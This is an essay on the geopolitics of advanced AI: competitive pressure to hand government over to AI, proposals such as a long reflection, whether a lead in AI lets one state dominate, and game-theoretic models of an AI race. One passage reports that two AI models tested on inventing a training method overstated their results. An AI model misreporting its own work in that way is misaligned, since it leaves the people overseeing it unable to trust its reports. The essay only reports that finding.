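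Assadi thinks competition could change values, so that a later generation would be free to choose but would no longer want what its ancestors wanted. For example, grandchildren who had never seen a human minister might find the idea strange and not bring human ministers back even if the competition stopped. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, minds running on computers compete for work until they lose conscious experience, because it does not make them more productive.

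Modern countries do keep some wasteful practices, however. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and they have not been conquered as a result. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary. Today's societies are far richer than survival requires, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every wasteful practice. If growth stopped, both protections could disappear. This makes his argument more persuasive for the distant future than for the next twenty years, when a country could probably fall some way behind without losing control of its affairs.

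An evolutionary future also need not be bad, since competition produced much of the present world, including many things people value. But there is no reason to expect the most competitive way of life to be the best.

### What could prevent it

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could forbid the ten countries to hand management over to AI. Countries might create one gradually by giving real enforcement powers to bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or a conqueror might impose one. It might also come from a movement that nobody has noticed yet. In the year 600, someone predicting who would soon rule the Middle East would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam. But no state has ever ruled the world, and one that did would bring back Caplan's problem.

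Strong multilateral coordination is the second condition. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing without help from the state, and they enforced the rules themselves. They divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The ten countries could promise each other to keep human managers, and each could deposit money that it would lose if it cheated. A country gains 2 points if it alone hands over, so a deposit worth more than 2 would remove the temptation if the others could prove what it had done. Proving it might be difficult, since a minister who signs whatever an AI recommends looks much like one who doesn't. Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry, because so many of the largest companies are American.

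The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, needs no agreement. The Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, kept hunting and gathering partly because farmers could not reach them by sea. Suppose the ten countries could defend themselves so easily that getting ahead gained a country only 1 point and falling behind lost it only 1. A country with human managers would then score 0 or −1, while one that handed over would score −2 or −3, so each country could live as it wished. Nuclear weapons give some countries part of this protection today, but Assadi does not know whether future technology will favour defenders or attackers.

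Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is hard to avoid if all three conditions fail. Its probability, leaving aside extinction and a takeover by AI, is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who put these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% would get a combined probability of 21%. To get 1%, they could put each at about 22%, but they would then have to think that strong coordination is very likely even without a world government, and that strong defence is very likely even if coordination also fails. Assadi gives no estimates, but is right that dismissing the danger takes a good deal of optimism.

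None of this requires countries to agree on a single future, though. Assadi counts a compromise as a chosen future even if it leaves nobody completely satisfied, so if the ten countries agreed only to keep people in charge and otherwise went their own ways, they would still have chosen their future. His argument is a good reason to coordinate against practices that nearly everyone dislikes.

### Waiting before deciding

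In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining its prospects, to a lasting low level. People would then begin a "long reflection" on what they really want, and act on the answer afterwards. *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths for this period ranging from centuries to perhaps a million years.

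Governments would have to agree in advance to make the world safe and to hold back from large, irreversible steps. Ord's examples of such steps include improving human biology through genetics and letting people adopt new biological forms. Holding back would favor countries that want humans to stay as they are, because they would get their way in the meantime, while a country eager for posthumans would have to wait for centuries.

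Ord would prefer the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he does not want a single world state to decide humanity's path. The reflection would be a public conversation, and humanity would act once it was confident enough about the broad shape of the future it wanted. It is much less clear who would judge when humanity had reached that point.

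The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, objects that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life. Nobody in 1900 chose to rebuild cities around the car, but within decades undoing that change would have cost a fortune. Hanson argues that preventing changes like this for centuries would require a far more intrusive authority than preventing a nuclear war would. Such an authority could fairly be called a world government. People would also get used to a static society and come to think it proper. If a small group could veto the end of the long reflection, it might never end.

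In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker doubts that people could work out the best future by philosophy alone. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that restricting physical progress would make people worse at reasoning, which would defeat the purpose of waiting.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson has little wish to steer the future by present values, so he naturally sees little benefit in the plan. That may explain his lack of enthusiasm, but it does not answer his point about how much power the plan would need. Ord has a better answer, because he asks for confidence before each drastic step and does not ask for everything else to stop. On that reading, the long reflection is mainly an agreement on limits and leaves the destination open.

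### Making every major party richer

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, instead looks for outcomes that all the major parties would prefer to fighting. He called this "Paretotopian goal alignment" in a 2018 talk, after the economists' term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Assadi cites him for the idea that greater wealth makes more bargains acceptable.

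Suppose two countries share 100 units of wealth, and each country's satisfaction rises by one point every time its wealth grows tenfold, so that 1 unit gives no points, 10 units give one and 100 give two. If they split the wealth equally, each has 50 units and about 1.7 points. If they fight, the winner has 100 units and the loser has 1. A country would therefore prefer to fight only if its chance of winning were above 85%. If AI raises the total to 10,000 units, an equal split gives each country about 3.7 points, while victory gives 4 and defeat still gives none. A country would then prefer to fight only if its chance of winning were above 92%.

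Countries would first have to agree on how to divide the gains and on what each could expect without a deal. They would decide by bargaining, and each could refuse. The gains might be enormous, but countries with nothing to bargain with might get little, since nobody needs their consent.

The calculation also depends on how quickly people are satisfied. A family gets more from its first house than from its tenth. But extra military power may not lose value in this way for a government that wants to be safe from its rival, and someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy minds may value the second half of it as much as the first. If satisfaction rose in step with wealth, the larger total would not help, and either country would fight if its chance of winning were better than even. Assadi adds that the human tendency to be satisfied could change. Drexler's approach is therefore more promising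 for sharing money, medicine and energy than for resolving conflicts over security or religious hopes.

### Blocking only what cannot be undone

Governments could also agree only to avoid a few irreversible steps, which is a smaller goal than a long reflection. Before signing, they would have to agree on a short list of these steps. It might include giving an AI system powers that people could not take back, releasing self-copying machines into the wild, and sending out probes to claim other stars. Each country could decide everything else for itself.

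The signatories would decide together, perhaps requiring a large majority to change the list. That requirement would make it hard for a temporary alliance to add its own moral views, but it would also let a minority keep a ban that turned out to be harmful. If each rule lapsed after twenty years unless the parties renewed it, no ban would continue by default, but a failed negotiation could suddenly make a very dangerous project legal.

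A list would also miss gradual change. The ten countries could hand over one office at a time, and no single transfer would be irreversible. Governments would need a way to notice how much they had handed over, such as a regular test of whether people could still run essential services without AI.

### Which agreements survive

The objections affect agreements on limits, shares and destination very differently.

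| Objection | Limits | Shares | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want different futures | Survive, because people with opposite hopes can fear the same disaster | Survive where each party gains | Fails without a bargain or force |
| An authority could make a mistake or a tyranny permanent | Survive if they are few and people can lift them | Survive if no one party controls the benefits | Fails if people cannot change course |
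| Institutions can adapt | Survive for disasters that allow no second attempt | Can often wait until the gains appear | Can wait |
| Without coordination, competition chooses | Survive, and become more necessary | Survive, and may reduce the pressure to compete | Gains some support, but limits could do the same work |

Limits are hardest to defend when only constant surveillance could prevent the danger. If anyone with a laptop could one day design a plague, enforcing a limit would require monitoring every home, and the authority doing so might have almost as much power as one that had chosen humanity's path. A limit on large data centres would require much less surveillance, since governments would need to monitor only a few thousand buildings.

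## Would a lead in intelligence let one state dominate?

People who want a treaty, an American lead or a credible threat of sabotage mostly assume that a country with far more intelligence at its disposal would have far more power. At the extreme, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could overpower all its rivals combined.

Domination can be less complete than that. Delaney would count China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party lost power, or if the country merely stopped being a great power. Britain stopped being one after the Second World War without anyone invading it. A rival's superintelligence could likewise end a country's status as a great power without an invasion.

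Getting from intelligence to domination takes four steps, and each has its doubters:

1. The leader's AI speeds up research, especially research on AI. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this growth would keep accelerating.
2. Faster research makes the leader's economy grow much faster. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to hold it back.
3. The leader builds weapons or defences that its rivals cannot match. The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear-armed rivals to find an answer.
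4. The leader uses them before its rivals catch up. Some analysts think spies would make any lead brief, as Rendall and colleagues note.

Intelligence might also help a state more directly, by improving its decisions. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to understand and adapt to events alongside military force and economic resources.

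### What six months are worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every *D* months and one country is *L* months ahead. Its AI is then better by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*):

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

A government therefore can't judge how much danger it is in if it knows only how many months it is behind. A six-month gap gives the leader a modest commercial edge in the second column, but could be a military emergency in the last.

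Monthly doubling would be extraordinary, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total amount of research AI systems can do is growing at least 25-fold a year. They multiply a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power for running models. At that rate, research capacity doubles about every two and a half months, and a six-month lead means having five times as much of it.

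Five times as many AI researchers would not make five times as many discoveries, because they would often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that 100 times as many researchers would do a year's research only about 30 times as fast. By the same rule, five times as many would do it 3.3 times as fast, and 64 times as many about 23 times as fast. The formula also leaves out experiments and factories, which do not speed up just because the AI does.

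### Could research run away?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In their model, this requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, because ideas get harder to find. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold, while the pace of technological progress stayed roughly the same. Even if AI progress slowed a good deal, they expect research effort to grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, which would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

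The margin, which looks enormous, depends on how far thinking can replace slow experiments such as drug trials. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful work and must wait for experiments that have to be run in sequence. Ten million times the research then speeds up progress only about 13 times, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear", but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, since mathematics, computing and simulation could advance quickly while medicine lagged.

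Progress would be even faster in an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does so again. Most inventions don't speed up their own development in this way. Photocopiers may have helped Xerox's engineers work slightly faster, but that did not lead to ever better photocopiers. For software progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even.

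Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that the most extreme kind of explosion, in which capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date, is harder to get than some economists' models suggest. He adds the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI to a better one. He proves that capability can head towards infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

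He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and computers become infinitely fast after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because someone still has to make the chips. After four years computers are 32 times as fast, and from then on their speed doubles every three months. That is still very fast growth, but a state with a six-month lead would have computers only four times as fast as its rival's.

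Ord also expects capability to level off eventually. If a rival followed the leader's path six months behind, the gap would widen while growth was speeding up and close as the leader neared the ceiling, so the leader would have limited time to use its advantage. The two countries might have different ceilings, though, since Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stall because of its hardware, its training data or the AI that started it.

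None of this reassures him. Even without an intelligence explosion, if AI made research only ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the human pace. He thinks AI-driven research would make it more likely that the winner takes everything.

Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Rendall and colleagues list as possibly one of the strongest opposing cases, challenges the assumption that growth will accelerate. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) summarises the objection that arguments for an intelligence explosion often rest on "undersupported premises" about growth. Thorstad points out that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains at games like chess.

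MacAskill and Moorhouse's model already includes the fact that new ideas get harder to find, so the disagreement there is about whether AI labour can grow fast enough to compensate. The chess example is weaker than it looks. A player's odds of winning rise tenfold with every 400 rating points, so, as Ord notes, the same record is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much better an AI must be to win a war. The objection about slow steps is the strongest, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote shows how much depends on those steps.

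Recent evidence is mixed. The twofold speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's investigators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

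*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test that Epoch AI ran in October. Models were asked to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI systems spent thousands of dollars on computing time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

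These findings are compatible. An AI that writes code and runs experiments can double the pace of a laboratory while people still supply the best ideas. If so, research is faster, but there is no runaway acceleration. Cutting the doubling time from twelve months to six would increase a six-month lead from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2. But Epoch tested only one invention, and newer models may do better.

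### Factories are slower

Research gives a country a military advantage only once the country has built something with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build factories that build more robots. In one of their examples, the stock of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a country with a six-month lead would have only about 15% more factories than its rival, so it could be far ahead in software but only slightly ahead in making submarines.

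A longer lead in industry would matter much more. If one country's industry doubled every two and a half years for a decade while that of an initially equal rival grew at 3% a year, the first country's industry would end up about 12 times as large as the rival's. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could later become much faster still. They also fear that such growth would favour authoritarian governments, which can force their people to save more and can ignore environmental rules. But the rival would have years to notice the new factories and copy them.

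Fearon, whose chapter appears in Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, adds that armies take time to absorb new weapons. If an AI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to set up production, settle thousands of small disputes about how to use it, and train soldiers. He suspects that AI's most important military effect may be to help one country run its arms industry far better than other countries run theirs.

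### Submarines, missiles and smugglers

North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a state like that without a strong ally would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Fearon compares war between the old great powers to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

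To escape this, a country with superintelligence would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them in flight. To illustrate how difficult the first would be, suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 99%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each submarine. A single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. The attacker would also have to destroy mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time.

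Nobody could rehearse such an attack. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success, since thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work on the first attempt. The defender could make the problem harder with decoys. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could move some to Lake Baikal and the United States could put some in Lake Superior, where hostile navies could not follow.

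Missile defence has a similar weakness. The defender must stop almost everything, while the attacker can add decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that are not missiles. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate government could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past the police, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.

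The calculation about submarines assumed that each one survives or sinks independently of the others. A superintelligence might find a single flaw that affected all of them, such as a way into the system that sends their orders. Fearon would isolate those systems from outside networks and use printed code tables, which can't be hacked. He also thinks that cutting communications would disarm a country only temporarily. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if an attack destroys the government, so a submarine that lost contact could still retaliate.

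He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or its officers. But he argues that if we assume superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, we can't compare policies, because none would work. It is more useful to ask for a particular route to victory and then look for a countermeasure. He makes a persuasive case that a large nuclear power couldn't be conquered suddenly, provided it has time to adapt. A country with only a few missiles in known places would be much less safe.

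Nuclear deterrence offers less protection against smaller defeats. China would not risk losing Shanghai to win back export markets from American companies, and the United States might not risk losing Chicago to defend a distant island. A state with a lead in AI could make many such gains one after another, each too small to justify nuclear war. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory that a nuclear opponent did not consider vital. His argument also does not cover the great majority of countries, which have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally sure to use them on their behalf.

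### How quickly rivals catch up

The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, does about as well on cybersecurity tests as the leading closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This gap excludes the leading companies' unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, such as the OpenAI model that settled the Navier–Stokes problem. If a laboratory secretly began an intelligence explosion, the measured gap might look normal while the real one grew.

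A rival could also steal the leader's models. Miles Brundage, in the collection from Perry World House, reports that RAND found the leading companies years away from reliable protection against skilled government hackers. Suppose capability doubles every month, so that a rival six months behind trails by a factor of 64. If it steals the leader's newest model, it catches up at once, and a month later it trails by a factor of only two. If it could repeat the theft every month, the gap would never grow larger than that. Theft is therefore most valuable to a rival that is behind when progress is fastest, which is also when leaders have the most reason to tighten security.

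A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Horinger could therefore run only about seven copies of the same model for every hundred at Colossus 2. This suggests that China could match the quality of American AI well before it could run as many copies, though comparing two data centres doesn't show the gap between the two countries, since China could build more or rent them abroad.

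Beijing may be content with that. Another contributor to the collection, Karl Mueller, suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans do the expensive pioneering, steal the results and try to put them to use faster. An American lead in research might then not become a lead in manufacturing or military power.

### Two leads from history

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but this monopoly did not let it dominate the world. During those four years, communists took power across much of eastern Europe, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

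America's advantage was limited. In mid-1948 it had only about 50 atomic bombs, and the planes that would deliver them were slow. The bombs could have killed enormous numbers of people but probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. Most Americans also had little desire for another war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

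By contrast, Europe's industrial lead helped it conquer much of the world. By a widely used estimate, Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian force with machine guns killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 soldiers. Steamships and railways carried troops and supplies inland, and quinine protected the troops from malaria.

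| | American nuclear monopoly | Europe's industrial lead |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | Four years | Generations |
| What it covered | One weapon, in small numbers | Weapons, transport, medicine and manufacturing |
| What the weaker side could do | Overrun western Europe | Rarely threaten Europe itself |
| How fast rivals copied it | Quickly, with help from spies | Usually slowly |
| Wish to conquer | Weak | Often strong |

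A weaker country had a better chance if it could get the new technology in time. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Japan, which American warships had forced to open its ports in the 1850s, industrialised quickly and defeated Russia in 1905.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that likens a country with the only superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés's steel, guns and horses do not by themselves explain that conquest. He also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed much of the population he was fighting.

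A lead in superintelligence would be broad, like Europe's, because intelligence is useful in almost every field. It would also be short and vulnerable to spies, like the American nuclear monopoly, though a few months' lead could be worth decades if research became fast enough. Europe's lead is the closer comparison for countries without nuclear weapons, while the early Cold War is a better guide for China, Russia or the United States. If one of those three fell behind, it would also be protected by a nuclear arsenal, which Stalin lacked for most of those years. A weaker state might also bargain for protection before any state had won.

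Europe's conquests did not produce a single ruler either. Britain industrialised first but never conquered France or Germany, which soon had factories and modern armies too. The great powers held each other off, at least until 1914, while they divided up Africa. Something similar could happen if the United States and China stayed within months of each other in AI and could each destroy the other's cities. Neither would rule the world, but together they might dominate most other countries.

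## Are states bound to race?

A government that thinks a lead in AI might let one country rule the world has a reason to hurry, even if it may be wrong. Many opponents of a treaty think this makes a race inevitable. They argue that each state gains by continuing to develop AI whatever its rivals do, so all of them will continue even if all would rather stop. Whether this is right depends on how much governments fear the technology itself and what they expect each other to do.

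### When defence looks like attack

In a security dilemma, fear alone can start an arms race, even if no state wants a war. For example, a state may fear tanks its neighbour bought to guard a border, because they could also be used to invade. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis to note that the problem is worse when weapons for attack and defence are hard to tell apart.

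A government that wanted AI only for defence would have trouble proving it. The same model that finds software flaws can help a government secure its own power grid or break into its rival's.

One state's strength alone does not start an arms race. The United States could destroy Britain, but British governments have not armed against it, because they do not expect an attack. China and the United States trust each other much less than Britain and the United States do.

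### Two games

Abraham and colleagues at RAND reduce the race to a choice between careful and hurried development. Suppose the first country to build strong AI gains 100 and the second gains 20. If both are careful or both hurry, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, it has a 70% chance. Hurrying also raises the risk of accidents, misuse and war, which lowers each country's expected payoff by 10, whichever of them hurries. The first figure in each cell is Country 1's payoff.

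| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 hurries | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 does better by hurrying whether Country 2 is careful (66 against 60) or hurries (50 against 34). The same is true for Country 2, so both hurry and get 50, although each would get 60 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't help, because each country would break its promise even if it were sure that the other would keep its own.

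Now raise the expected cost from 10 to 30 and leave everything else alone.

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| Country 1 hurries | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 now prefers to be careful too (60 against 46). If Country 2 hurries, Country 1 still hurries, because it will suffer the loss from haste anyway and hurrying improves its chance of coming first. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. It is stable for both countries to be careful or for both to hurry, and each will choose care if it thinks there is more than a 53% chance that the other will. The game takes this form once the loss from haste exceeds 16 points. That threshold is the extra 20% chance of winning that a country gets by hurrying alone, multiplied by the 80 points between first and second place.

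Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that a race to superintelligence belongs to the second kind. They argue that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race, above all the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND similarly finds that adding existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

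The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* measures how good victory is and how bad doom is against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If doom is *k* times as bad as victory is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of doom passes 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The harm of losing the race does not affect this threshold, because nobody loses if everybody stops, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other. In the second table, if coming second were worth 0 instead of 20, each country would have to be 67% sure that the other would stop.

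One reader of the essay replied that leaders may weigh these outcomes differently from their citizens. A superintelligence built quickly could let an ageing ruler live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The essay's author doubts that many government officials think this way, but suspects that some heads of AI companies do.

### Punishing a cheat in time

Governments make these choices repeatedly, so if a country cheats this year, its rival may retaliate next year. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. However, Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of strong AI ends the repeated game, after which it may be too late to punish a country that cheated.

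Go back to the first table and suppose that both countries promise to be careful. If one catches the other hurrying, both will hurry from then on. Suppose also that strong AI has a 20% chance of arriving before anyone notices the cheating. Ignoring any profits made in the meantime, a cheat can expect

0.2 × 66 + 0.8 × 50 = 53.2,

which is less than the 60 it would get by keeping its promise. If the chance is 80%, cheating is worth 62.8 and the promise fails. The break-even point is 62.5%. Cooperation is therefore easier while strong AI still looks distant, and catching cheats sooner helps in the same way as having more time.

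### Knowing too much about a rival

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest well-known model of an AI race, teams can trade safety for speed. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster for everyone.

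Suppose two rival teams each think the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. One has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.3, and both know this. The leader cuts its safety to 0.2, because the other team could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain if that team won. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have won with complete safety.

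Ignorance makes both teams more careful. Suppose they know only that capabilities range from 0 to 2. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 gains about half a percentage point in its chance of winning. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a 1% risk of disaster, so it gains nothing. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2:

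| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two rivals with half the enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five bitter rivals | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams is very dangerous, while reducing enmity helps. Surprisingly, information about rivals' progress can increase the danger, which complicates Faggella's call for transparency. If inspectors told the US government that China was three weeks behind, American companies might drop their remaining safety tests. But the model doesn't include agreements between teams, so it can't show the benefit of checking whether rivals are keeping one. Governments that had agreed to stop could verify that nobody was training a forbidden AI system without publishing how close each laboratory had come to superhuman intelligence.

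Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter rival. That assumption makes recklessness more attractive than it would be to someone who feared extinction more than defeat.

### Four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, but the paper gives its formulas in full, so anyone can test them.

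In their model, published in May, two states each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities affect the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 for equals.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. If *C* is 5, losing control is five times as bad as a safe victory is good.
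- Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker state wins despite the gap.

A state that pauses takes no risk of catastrophe, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of researchers. Median estimates for extinction are often around 5%, but researchers consider catastrophes in general more likely. Nobody has measured this risk, but 15% is a reasonable guess.

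If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost, as if its capability had risen by 0.15. Each state's expected payoff is then

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *s* is its own safety level and *r* is its rival's, each 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race.

In the first case, two rivals are equal, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time. The table shows each state's payoff.

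| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world "preemption", and for equal rivals it is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This is an assurance game, which they call "trust". When *C* is 10, each state would pause even if its rival raced, because joining the race would be worse than letting the rival race alone. They call this "safe harmony". Preemption changes to trust when *C* is about 1.59, and trust changes to safe harmony when *C* is about 8.86.

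The trust a state needs in its rival before pausing varies widely within the middle world. When *C* is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. When *C* is 5, 20% is enough. So governments that came to fear loss of control more would need less trust in each other to pause.

The fourth world, "subversion", needs a clear leader. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice. The payoffs when *C* is 2 are as follows, with the leader's first:

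| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid a catastrophe. The laggard races regardless of what the leader does, because racing against a careful leader raises its own chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. Both states race when *C* is below 1.35, and both pause when it is above 3.56.

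This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who thought a lead would let the United States be careful. But when *C* is 2, a lead also rules out a mutual pause, which two equals could have kept if they trusted each other. When *C* is 5, a lead makes a mutual pause easier, because the leader and the laggard would both pause without the trust that equals would still need.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once *C* passes 0.81. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.76, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

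### Small cheats and real halts

Some of these results depend on allowing only two choices. Suppose a state could also race gently, taking a 5% risk for a boost of 0.05. With equal rivals and a *C* of 2, racing gently against a pausing rival is worth 0.53, while pausing is worth 0.50 and racing at full speed 0.45. The mutual pause in the world of trust is then no longer stable. If states can cheat by arbitrarily small amounts, *C* has to reach 4 before a mutual pause is stable, compared with 1.59 in the original model. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a third option might change the game, and this one makes a moratorium considerably harder to keep.

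When both states "pause" in the formulas, one of them still builds a superintelligence, but with perfect safety, so a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to equal rivals. A moratorium like the one Scher and colleagues propose would instead leave both without a superintelligence for years. A government might value that at more than 0.50 if it was content with the world as it is, or at less if it badly wanted cures for its ageing population.

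If a pausing state really stops, it has no chance of winning against a racer but still bears the risk of catastrophe. It would always do better to join the race, which rules out safe harmony and leaves only preemption and trust, as in the RAND model.

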